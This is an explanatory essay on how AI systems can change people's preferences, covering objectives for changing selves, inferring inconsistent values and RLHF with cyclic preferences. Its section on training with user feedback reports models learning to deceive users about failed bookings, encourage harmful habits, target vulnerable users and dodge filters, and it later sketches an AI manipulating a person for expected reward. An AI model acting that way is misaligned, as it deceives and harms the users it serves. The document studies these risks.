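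Natural-shift reward allows for changes that would have happened anyway, so it avoids some lock-in. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing. Privileged reward works well if someone picks the right θ*, but the disagreement was about which values are right. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an objective of this kind, in which the AI serves what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. No one can put a person in that state to ask her what she wants.

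The two objectives that succeed in all three cases do so by leaving people alone. Constrained real-time reward would also prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job, since people use both to change. ParetoUD does allow some influence, as in the case of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided, cook and teacher versions all agree that staying undecided would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career. ParetoUD applies the unanimity rule to the possible versions of one person, with inaction as the baseline. It doesn't require the versions' scores to be comparable, but it permits only inaction for both Bob and Diana.

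ParetoUD also gives a veto to versions of a person that may never exist. It counts every cognitive state that some policy could produce, including those that only manipulation would produce. For example, an AI couldn't teach Bob to judge evidence better if the conspiracy theorist he might have become would object.

### Why changing the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem

Bob is safe from an AI that maximises real-time reward over only one or two steps, which suggests keeping the horizon short. An AI that plans over five steps can't learn a manipulation that takes ten, and if influence lowers reward at first, a short horizon leaves less time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues consider deterministic cases with two possible reward functions, where a person who changes to the second can't return to the first. They prove that if the AI can earn a higher average real-time reward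 per step after the change than it could without it, then for every sufficiently long horizon, the best policy is to change the person.

But a short horizon also hides long-term costs. If the news site plans only one step ahead, it shows clickbait, because clickbait is worth 8 and news is worth 5. If it plans two steps ahead, it starts with news, because news followed by clickbait is worth 13 and clickbait followed by news is worth 10. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it keeps putting off the clickbait and never shows it. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon might also allow a recommender system to discover how to addict its users.

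There may not even be a single horizon beyond which influencing a person is the better policy. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influencing her gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by one at each later step. Over five steps, influence totals 4, compared with 5 for leaving her alone. Over six steps, it totals 10, compared with 6. Influence remains better up to fifteen steps, then becomes worse again. A developer who knew about this one kind of influence could choose a suitable horizon, but a real system has many kinds available, each with its own thresholds.

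It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site picks videos one at a time, each time choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The session's length depends on the videos the system will show later. If the developers keep retraining the prediction model on data from the latest version of the system, each round improves the policy for whole sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, this process leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. They add that real predictions are often inaccurate and that users and content keep changing, so actual systems may fall well short of that policy.

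### Philosophers on changing selves

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed past desires in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, Ruth may want cake on Sunday only if she still feels like it then. But a young man may want to be a poet whether or not he will still want it later. If he loses the desire, does it still give him a reason to write poems?

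It seems odd to say that a person's past desires should still count. But someone who thinks Ruth should save for a retirement she doesn't yet care about gives weight to her future desires. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, her past desires should count too. Parfit contrasts this concern for a whole life with the view that a rational person acts on her present aims. Carroll and colleagues describe him as arguing that nobody can really evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at some particular moment. The present-aim view resembles the initial-reward objective, especially if the AI uses the person's current values each time it makes a new plan.

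In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. Suppose Ruth scores staying in town at 7 and moving near her parents at 4. If she moves, she will come to care more about her family and score the move at 9. If she stays, her values won't change. Let w be the weight on her present self and 1 − w the weight on her later self. Moving is then worth 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, and staying is worth 7, so she should move if w is below 0.4.

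Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward, but they raise two difficulties. First, Ruth's plans may become inconsistent if she chooses new weights at each decision. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.3 today, she plans to move next year. If next year she gives her self at that time a weight of 0.5, and her values are otherwise the same, she stays. Second, her present scores may already reflect how much she cares about her later satisfaction, in which case the weighted average counts that concern twice.

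The theory was meant for people making their own decisions, and an AI that can influence Ruth creates a further problem. If the AI could make her so enthusiastic about living near her parents that she scored the move at 20, moving would be worth 4 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 7.2, even with a weight of 0.8 on her present self. The AI could therefore justify almost any change by making her later self happy enough with it, unless that self gets no weight.

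L. A. Paul doubts that people can choose rationally in such cases. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she discusses decisions such as whether to have a child. A person can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. Paul concludes that the usual method of comparing expected values gives such a person no basis for choosing. Paul later wrote that Pettigrew's reply did not convince her. An AI with records of thousands of people who had moved near ageing parents might tell Ruth how people like her usually feel afterwards. Ruth would then know more about what to expect, but she still wouldn't know whether to judge the move by her present values or her later ones.

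### Which changes are legitimate

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to rank Ruth's selves if it can tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. The literature on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, offers two tests. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment afterwards. Bob's conversion passes this test because he is glad of it afterwards. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have produced the approval, and proposed that people should approve both before and after. Bob's conversion fails this stricter test, but so does nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired. ParetoUD extends this idea from a single nudge to a policy that may influence someone over many steps.

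To tell Bob and Diana apart, we probably have to look at how each change comes about. Nora Ammann, who writes about malleable values and AI alignment, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to turn it into limits that developers could impose on an AI system. They argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, since even asking for a preference can help to create one. They also consider ParetoUD too cautious to be useful, because inaction always passes its test.

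In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from momentary wants and practical goals to identity and abstract values. The AI maximises an estimate of her well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the total conflict between the layers, Σ γᵗDₜ, must stay below a limit, where Dₜ is the amount of conflict at step t.
- **Reflective endorsement:** by the values she has at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a limit.
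- **Bounded influence:** her expected preferences must not move too far from what they would have been under a baseline policy, either at any one step or summed over all steps.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the expected error in beliefs that shape her preferences must not increase.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this one.

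These constraints can distinguish Bob from Diana because the model tracks beliefs separately from preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob violates epistemic integrity, but nudging Diana to exercise needn't involve any false belief. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, since he approves in the end, but it could protect Derek if he still hates being a poet.

Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, however. If an assistant makes Ruth care less about her parents without telling her anything false, bounded influence might be the only constraint that could stop it, and its formula is flawed. It adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change of size 1 counts as 100 over a hundred steps, while a change of size 10 that disappears after five steps counts as only 50. The separate limit for each step is meant to slow change, but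 it restricts how far her preferences are from the baseline at that step, not how fast they got there.

Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits, the measure of distance or the baseline, and they acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgements. For an AI tutor, they suggest comparing the student's development with what it would have been under a human tutor. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose current path involves addiction or violence. To set the limits, a developer would therefore still have to decide which changes are good for Ruth.

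### What happens when models train on user feedback

All these cases are thought experiments, so they don't show that training would find and exploit such incentives. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it would. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model generated the users' reactions. The researchers then trained the first model to produce more of what got a thumbs up and less of what got a thumbs down.

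The conversations covered four kinds of situation:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| A booking tool fails without the user seeing it | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
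| A user asks a political question | Agree with the user's views, however extreme |

This behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

In real life, many people with a harmful habit would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. Even when such users made up 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The descriptions portrayed vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

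Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change in the trained models. Adding ordinary safety examples during training didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying, but the model learned to discourage the user from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

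Only the third situation closely resembles Bob's. In the first and the last, the model flatters wishes or opinions that the user already has, and in the second it mostly deceives the user about a fact. In the third, its advice affects what the user does, which then affects how the user rates the rest of the conversation. But Williams and colleagues designed these simulated users to have a good experience whenever they took the harmful action, and call this set-up unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to influence people when doing so is rewarded, but much weaker evidence of how often real people would reward such influence.

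The harmful behaviour appeared in conversations of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns did not increase it significantly, but that training was also unstable, so the researchers couldn't tell whether longer planning horizons are more dangerous in themselves.

Real platforms affect their users. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, researchers randomly chose people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American elections, and these people became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment tested whether a system had learned to change people because doing so earned it more reward.

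Wen and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test with real people, finding that RLHF can lead language models to mislead human evaluators into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that this probably understates the danger from user feedback, because a model usually knows nothing about its evaluator but can learn a lot about a user during a conversation. Still, the evaluators' false beliefs about whether an answer was correct are a much smaller change than the one Bob undergoes.

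## Inferring inconsistent values from behaviour

An AI has to infer Ruth's scores from what she does. If her choices are inconsistent, it has to infer how she reasons at the same time. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats every departure from the best plan as a random error, so someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit appears to value smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) explained some of these departures by modelling a person who discounts hyperbolically and may have false beliefs.

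### A walk past a doughnut shop

In their main example, someone walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Here is a version with numbers. A doughnut gives Ruth 10 when she eats it and −6 one step later. Lunch at the café gives her nothing at first and 14 one step later. One doughnut shop is three steps from her door. The café is six steps away by a street that passes the other doughnut shop, which is four steps from her door. She can also take an eight-step detour to the café that avoids both shops. With k = 1, her options are worth:

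| Destination | From home | One step from the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 | 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 |
| Café by the short route | 14/8 = 1.75 | 14/5 = 2.8 |
| Café by the detour | 14/10 = 1.4 | – |

If Ruth is naive, she sets out for the café by the short route and ends up eating a doughnut. If she is sophisticated, she knows the short route would end at the second doughnut shop, which is worth only 1 to her now, so she takes the detour.

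Her route is therefore more informative than her meal. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the first shop. If an observer knows that she is naive, how much she values doughnuts and how fast she discounts, and sees her give in at the second shop, the later benefit of the café must be between 10.4 and 15. If it were lower, she would have gone straight to the first shop, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the second. If she is instead sophisticated and takes the detour, the benefit must be between 13 and 15.

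In practice, the observer has to infer all of this together. Let θ stand for a complete description of the person: her utilities, her beliefs, her discount rate k, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Evans and colleagues apply Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

For every candidate θ, their algorithm calculates how probable the observed route would be and multiplies this by how plausible θ was beforehand.

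In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop on two walks and took the detour to the café on a third. The algorithm inferred a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, and a higher one when its prior gave less weight to very noisy choices. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as a mistake.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought that she preferred the café. The researchers take this as agreement with their algorithm, but it is weak evidence because the split is nearly even. In another experiment, 120 people first saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated explanations for a new walk that ended at the second doughnut shop or took the detour. Explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it got the highest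 ratings.

People who knew nothing about the walker's past or beliefs mentioned temptation less often. More of them suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, preferred the other branch, or took the detour to reach a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The algorithm also ranked such explanations above time inconsistency, which produces these routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

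These comparisons show that the algorithm's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but both could be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Opposite values behind the same choice

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which flaws a person could have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without deciding this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A rational planner chooses the best policy for R, while other planners include biases. The observer already knows the person's policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and looks for pairs that satisfy

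p(R) = π

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. For example, suppose that Ruth always takes cake when she can have cake or fruit:

| Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Cake |
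| 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Cake |

In the first row Ruth is rational and likes cake, while in the second she is anti-rational and dislikes it. An AI that believed the first would bring her cake, and an AI that believed the second would keep it away from her. Watching her for longer wouldn't help an observer tell which row is correct, because the observer already knows everything she would do.

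Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so Ruth's real values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

Some of the simplest pairs are clearly implausible. One gives Ruth a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, which makes her perfectly rational. Another gives her no values, as in the last row of the table. These pairs are simple because they contain almost nothing beyond the information needed to reproduce her policy, which any pair that fits must contain.

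A believable account of Ruth would need much more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she would pay for wine by a different amount. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the account more complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, because someone could otherwise invent one in which the right account is the shortest.

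To break the tie, an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about values or reasoning that can't come from observation alone. The simplest is that Ruth gets what she wants more often than she would by chance, which rules out the second row. Evans and colleagues make this assumption by using the usual formula for noisy choices, exp(β × expected utility), and requiring β to be at least 0. A negative β would allow the anti-rational Ruth again, because multiplying both β and her utilities by −1 leaves every probability unchanged.

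An observer could also study Ruth in tasks where her goal is known, such as a card game she is trying to win, and assume that she reasons the same way about food. If her play changed when the goal did, this would help to rule out the last row. The assumption would be wrong if she chooses food more impulsively than she plays cards.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that his cards are even better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell from her code whether she was calculating odds or judging Bob's behaviour. But an observer looking inside a human brain would first have to know which activity represents the cards,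 which also requires assumptions.

The doubt that remains can give an AI a reason to change someone. Suppose that an AI can earn 5 by Ruth's present values if it leaves them alone. It could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide, which would be worth 4.5 by her present values. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her new wish would reflect what she really values in that situation, and that satisfying it would then be worth 100, manipulation has an expected value of

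0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4.5 ≈ 5.5

The AI would therefore manipulate her although it is 99 per cent sure that this would be worse for her.

### What a hyperbolic discounter's choices leave open

Now suppose the observer knows exactly how Ruth reasons, including how she discounts and how noisy her choices are. The observer might want to learn her rewards to predict what she would do if she were more patient. Skalse and Abate prove that her behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough for this, even with unlimited data.

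For example, on Friday morning Ruth can stay in bed, which is worth 0, or swim, which is unpleasant at first and does her good one step later. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Reward for the swim | Reward one step later | Value to Ruth (hyperbolic, k = 1) | Value to a patient Ruth (exponential, γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | −4 + 6/2 = −1 | −4 + 0.9 × 6 = 1.4 |
| −2 | 2 | −2 + 2/2 = −1 | −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2 |

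Under both reward functions, Ruth finds swimming worse than staying in bed by 1, so by the Bradley–Terry formula she swims on 27 per cent of mornings. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which reward function is hers. But a patient Ruth would swim under the first and stay in bed under the second, so an AI trying to help her do what a patient Ruth would do couldn't tell whether to wake her.

The general version relies on an idea called potential shaping. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows. Since noisy choices depend only on differences in value, they stay the same if a second reward function lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s):

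Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 0 when Ruth wakes up and 4 after she has swum. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a naive or sophisticated person determines her reward function up to exactly this kind of change if the number of steps has an upper limit. The values Q must be the ones that a naive or sophisticated person would calculate.

This leaves a great deal open. Let d(t) be the weight Ruth gives to a reward t steps away, and let f(R) be the policy she follows if her reward function is R. Then for every reward function R₁ there is another, R₂, for which

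f(R₁) = f(R₂)

but R₁ and R₂ have different best policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. This holds in any environment with a limited number of steps where an action can affect the chance of reaching some later state, unless d(1)/d(0) = γ.

For a hyperbolic discounter, d(1)/d(0) is 1/(1 + k), so the exception for k = 1 is γ = 0.5. Both reward functions in the table then give swimming the same value, −1, for the exponential discounter too. But the two discounters' weights match only up to a delay of one step. At two steps, Ruth's weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the weights differ at some delay that can occur, the ambiguity returns in at least one environment.

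The problem also arises with consistent people. Watching someone who discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.5 doesn't reveal what she would do with a factor of 0.9. The difficulty comes from learning a reward function from someone who discounts one way and using it for someone who discounts another way.

Observing a new kind of choice can distinguish two particular reward functions. Suppose that on Sunday Ruth can commit to swimming on Friday, and that the benefit comes on Saturday. With one step per day, committing is worth −4/6 + 6/7 ≈ 0.19 under the first reward function and −2/6 + 2/7 ≈ −0.05 under the second, so she is more likely to commit under the first. But the theorem also applies to the environment that includes this choice, so there would still be other pairs of reward functions that her behaviour couldn't distinguish.

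An observer can also limit the possible reward functions in advance. Evans and colleagues attached utility to restaurants rather than to every step of a walk, which is one reason they could learn so much from a single route. For Ruth's swim, knowing how unpleasant she finds the cold water would be enough.

### Rewards that take turns

A single reward function sometimes fits behaviour badly because a person or an animal pursues different goals at different times. For example, a thirsty mouse heads for water and, after drinking, may look for somewhere to rest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method for long recordings of such behaviour.

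SWIRL assumes that at each time t the animal is in one of a few hidden modes, zₜ, each with its own reward function. The observer sees where the animal is and what it does, but not its mode. The probability of the next mode depends on the present mode and on the animal's state, sₜ:

P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ)

The state matters because a mouse near the water has probably just drunk and may soon pursue something else, while a mouse far from it may be getting thirsty again. Within each mode, rewards and actions can also depend on the last few states as well as the current one.

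It would be easy to infer the rewards if the modes were known, and easy to infer the modes if the rewards were known. Ke and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess about the reward functions and the probabilities of switching.
2. Use this guess to calculate how likely each mode is at each moment of the recording.
3. Fit each mode's reward function again, counting each moment in proportion to the probability that the animal was in that mode, and update the switching probabilities.
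4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

For example, suppose that the rest of the recording gives a 30 per cent chance that the mouse is looking for water. It now takes a step towards the water, which it would do with a probability of 0.8 if it wanted water and 0.2 if it wanted to go home. The chance that it wants water becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent

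In the next round of fitting, 63 per cent of this step counts towards the reward function for water and the rest towards the one for going home. The procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so the result may depend on the starting guess.

Ke and colleagues tested SWIRL on simulated data and on two recordings of real animals, and report that it outperformed models without history dependence. The two main models they compared it with, including one from *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), already let rewards change within a recording. The comparison with those two therefore measures how much history dependence improves predictions of behaviour, not how much using several reward functions instead of one does.

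*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* reports that dynamic IRL, which lets the weights on a few goals change smoothly, gave the most accurate predictions of animal behaviour at the time. A fair comparison with a single reward function has to use behaviour that was not used for fitting, because a model with extra modes can always fit its own data at least as well.

Better predictions also don't show that the mouse's values are inconsistent. A single reward function might describe the mouse just as well if the state included thirst. Behaviour may also change because someone is still learning how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person improve with practice. It proves that some methods of inferring her reward function have guarantees in this setting and that other guarantees are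 impossible.

SWIRL might find that Ruth has a weekday mode that favours swimming and a weekend mode that favours cake. It would show when each mode is likely to be active, but not which one an AI should help. It derives the behaviour in each mode from that mode's reward function alone. In the model, weekday Ruth would therefore make no plans to restrain weekend Ruth, so it couldn't explain why she might ask a friend to hide the cake.

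### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

Online platforms infer what people want from their behaviour, often assuming that people watch more of what they value more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this assumption can fail even if a platform's only goal is to benefit its users. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

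In their model, a user has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. After each item, system 1 is drawn to the next one with probability p. If it is, the user keeps watching without thinking about it. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. For every item watched, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have done instead.

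A session therefore has two parts. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. System 1 then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to system 2 and still cost W each. If the user visits at all, the expected length of the session, T, and its expected benefit to system 2, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that Ruth watches cookery videos, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. She wants to watch five videos on average and gains 2 from each of them. If the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, p rises:

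| p | Videos she would watch | Benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | −9, so she stays away |

Ruth watches more and benefits less, until a visit is no longer worthwhile and she quits. The platform's measured engagement rises steadily and then suddenly drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example that value is 10/11, where Ruth watches 15 videos and gains exactly as much as she loses.

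An experiment that compares average session lengths can't distinguish between two changes the platform might make. If the platform improves its videos so that q rises to 0.9 while p stays at 0, Ruth watches ten on average and gains 20. If it raises p to 5/6 instead, she also watches ten on average but gains only 5.

A rise in p can benefit Ruth, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + 0.8p. A visit is then worth most to her when p is 0.5, at 11 compared with 10 when p is 0. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.93, where she watches almost 19 videos and again gains nothing.

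Engagement can also mislead when system 1 has no influence. A long series of cookery lessons might have q = 0.9 and v = 1.5, so Ruth watches ten videos and gains 5. A shorter series with q = 0.8 and v = 3 would have given her 10 from five videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximising engagement fails to maximise benefit, the most engaging content must either appeal more to system 1 or hold system 2's interest for longer with less value per item. If no content appeals much to system 1 and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

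The model makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. It also assumes that Ruth knows what a visit will be worth to her on average, so the platform can never make her worse off than staying away would. A naive Ruth who overlooked system 1 would expect to gain 10 from every visit, and would keep coming back even when p was 0.95 and each visit left her worse off by 9.

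Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to learn what they can't infer from behaviour. If Ruth says she wanted to watch five videos and she watched ten, the model implies that p/(1 − p) = 5, so p is about 0.83. The platform could also ask how satisfied she was after sessions of different lengths. If her satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but hard to stop watching. Minimising the time people regret would be a poor goal, because that time is also zero for someone who never visits.

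## Training AI models on preferences that cycle, conflict or drift

RLHF converts people's comparisons into scores even when the comparisons are inconsistent. Suppose that an assistant can give three answers to a question. Raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70 per cent preference means a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 between two scores, so the scores would have to satisfy

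u(A) − u(B) = 0.85

u(B) − u(C) = 0.85

u(C) − u(A) = 0.85

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 2.55, so no scores fit.

If raters see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, as they were for Ruth's Sunday cycle. But suppose the model supplying the answers gives A and B twice as often as C. Raters then see A against B twice as often as either other pair, and the best-fitting scores become about 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B. A policy that maximises this score always gives A, although raters prefer C to A 70 per cent of the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry formula can't match people's preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on which answers the raters compared.

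### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues do without scores. They train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. Two policies then play a game in which each answers the same question, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. Developers would deploy the policy that both players use in the Nash equilibrium. In the 70 per cent cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time:

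| Policy | Wins against always A | Wins against always B | Wins against always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Each answer a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No rival beats the even mixture more than half the time, because any answer the rival gives is equally likely to be compared with the same answer, one it usually beats, or one it usually loses to.

The players in this game are candidate policies for the AI, not Ruth's selves or motives. A cycle in her preferences would affect the payoffs, but the game doesn't explain what causes it.

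The equilibrium can look odd when the cycle is lopsided. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent, and C to A 60 per cent. A does best on average, winning 65 per cent of its comparisons against B and C. But the equilibrium chooses A and B only one time in six each, and C two times in three, because C beats A. The equilibrium protects against the most damaging rival, while a fitted score reflects average performance. It isn't obvious why a user who will see only one answer should want protection against the most damaging rival.

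Finding the equilibrium takes some care, because a policy that simply improves against its latest version may move from A to C, then to B, and back to A. In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the original model.
2. Estimate how often each answer beats the blend's answers.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the blend by exp(η × its win rate), where η sets the step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

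They prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each player pays a penalty for departing from the original model. After T rounds, the policy's distance from this equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/T. Many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches an equilibrium, and using that average can require storing many copies of a large language model, which takes a lot of memory. The proof covers policies written as a table of probabilities, and the neural-network version only approximates the algorithm.

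Munos and colleagues tried that version on summarising text. PaLM 2, a Google language model acting as the judge, chose the best variant's summaries over those of an RLHF model in 60 per cent of comparisons. They say the experiment shows how to implement the method but does not show that it is superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned models of preference.

### Cycles without an inconsistent person

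Training data usually pool many people's preferences, and the pooled preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's do. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters whose rankings follow the same pattern as Ruth's three moods, so two of the three raters prefer each answer to the next in the cycle.

The inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used to test for real cycles also applies here. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by the same majority. If every rater has a consistent ranking and developers assign raters to pairs at random, that majority can't exceed two-thirds. At 70 per cent, the sum in the inequality is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, above the limit of 1, so disagreement between consistent raters can't be the whole explanation. Telling 70 per cent from 67 would take a lot of data.

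Policies can form a cycle even when all raters agree. Suppose that raters always prefer the better answer, and that the quality of three policies' answers varies like the prizes in the three lotteries that each beat the next more than half the time. The policies then form the same cycle, even though a single score ranks the answers perfectly. The best policy is to give the highest-quality answer every time.

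*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair if and only if the majority's choices contain no cycle. When three raters rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18. But the paper proves that with three or more raters, this chance approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof allows some departures from random rankings, but raters who share standards may depart further than it allows.

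Among a thousand answers, a cycle may also involve only bad ones. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that answer, whether or not the others form cycles.

Reproducing exact percentages is harder than reproducing majorities. Differences between Bradley–Terry scores add up, so for any three options, the percentages for two pairs determine the percentage for the third pair. The formula can therefore fail to fit even when there is no cycle. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies when the formula can represent all the probabilities.

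### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A preference model that reads two answers together must run again for every pair, so comparing 100 answers takes 4,950 runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a general preference model that needs only one run per answer. It gives each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two, x and y, which place the answer on a plane. The score of answer 1 against answer 2 is

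s = x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

and raters prefer answer 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

If three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each scores 0.87 against the next, which gives it a 70 per cent probability of being preferred. The model therefore fits the cycle, which no Bradley–Terry scores could do. If every answer has y = 1, the formula reduces to x₁ − x₂, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

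Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per answer are enough to reproduce any pattern of preference among k answers. Because the model can fit any pattern, as Kalai and colleagues' multiple rankings could, only its predictions about new comparisons can be evidence for it.

To test it on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used answers with separate ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. They changed the criterion from pair to pair so that the preferences formed a cycle. Answer A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Their model predicted all of these preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50 and 63 per cent right. The model can therefore learn cycles that researchers construct, but the test doesn't show that real raters produce many of them.

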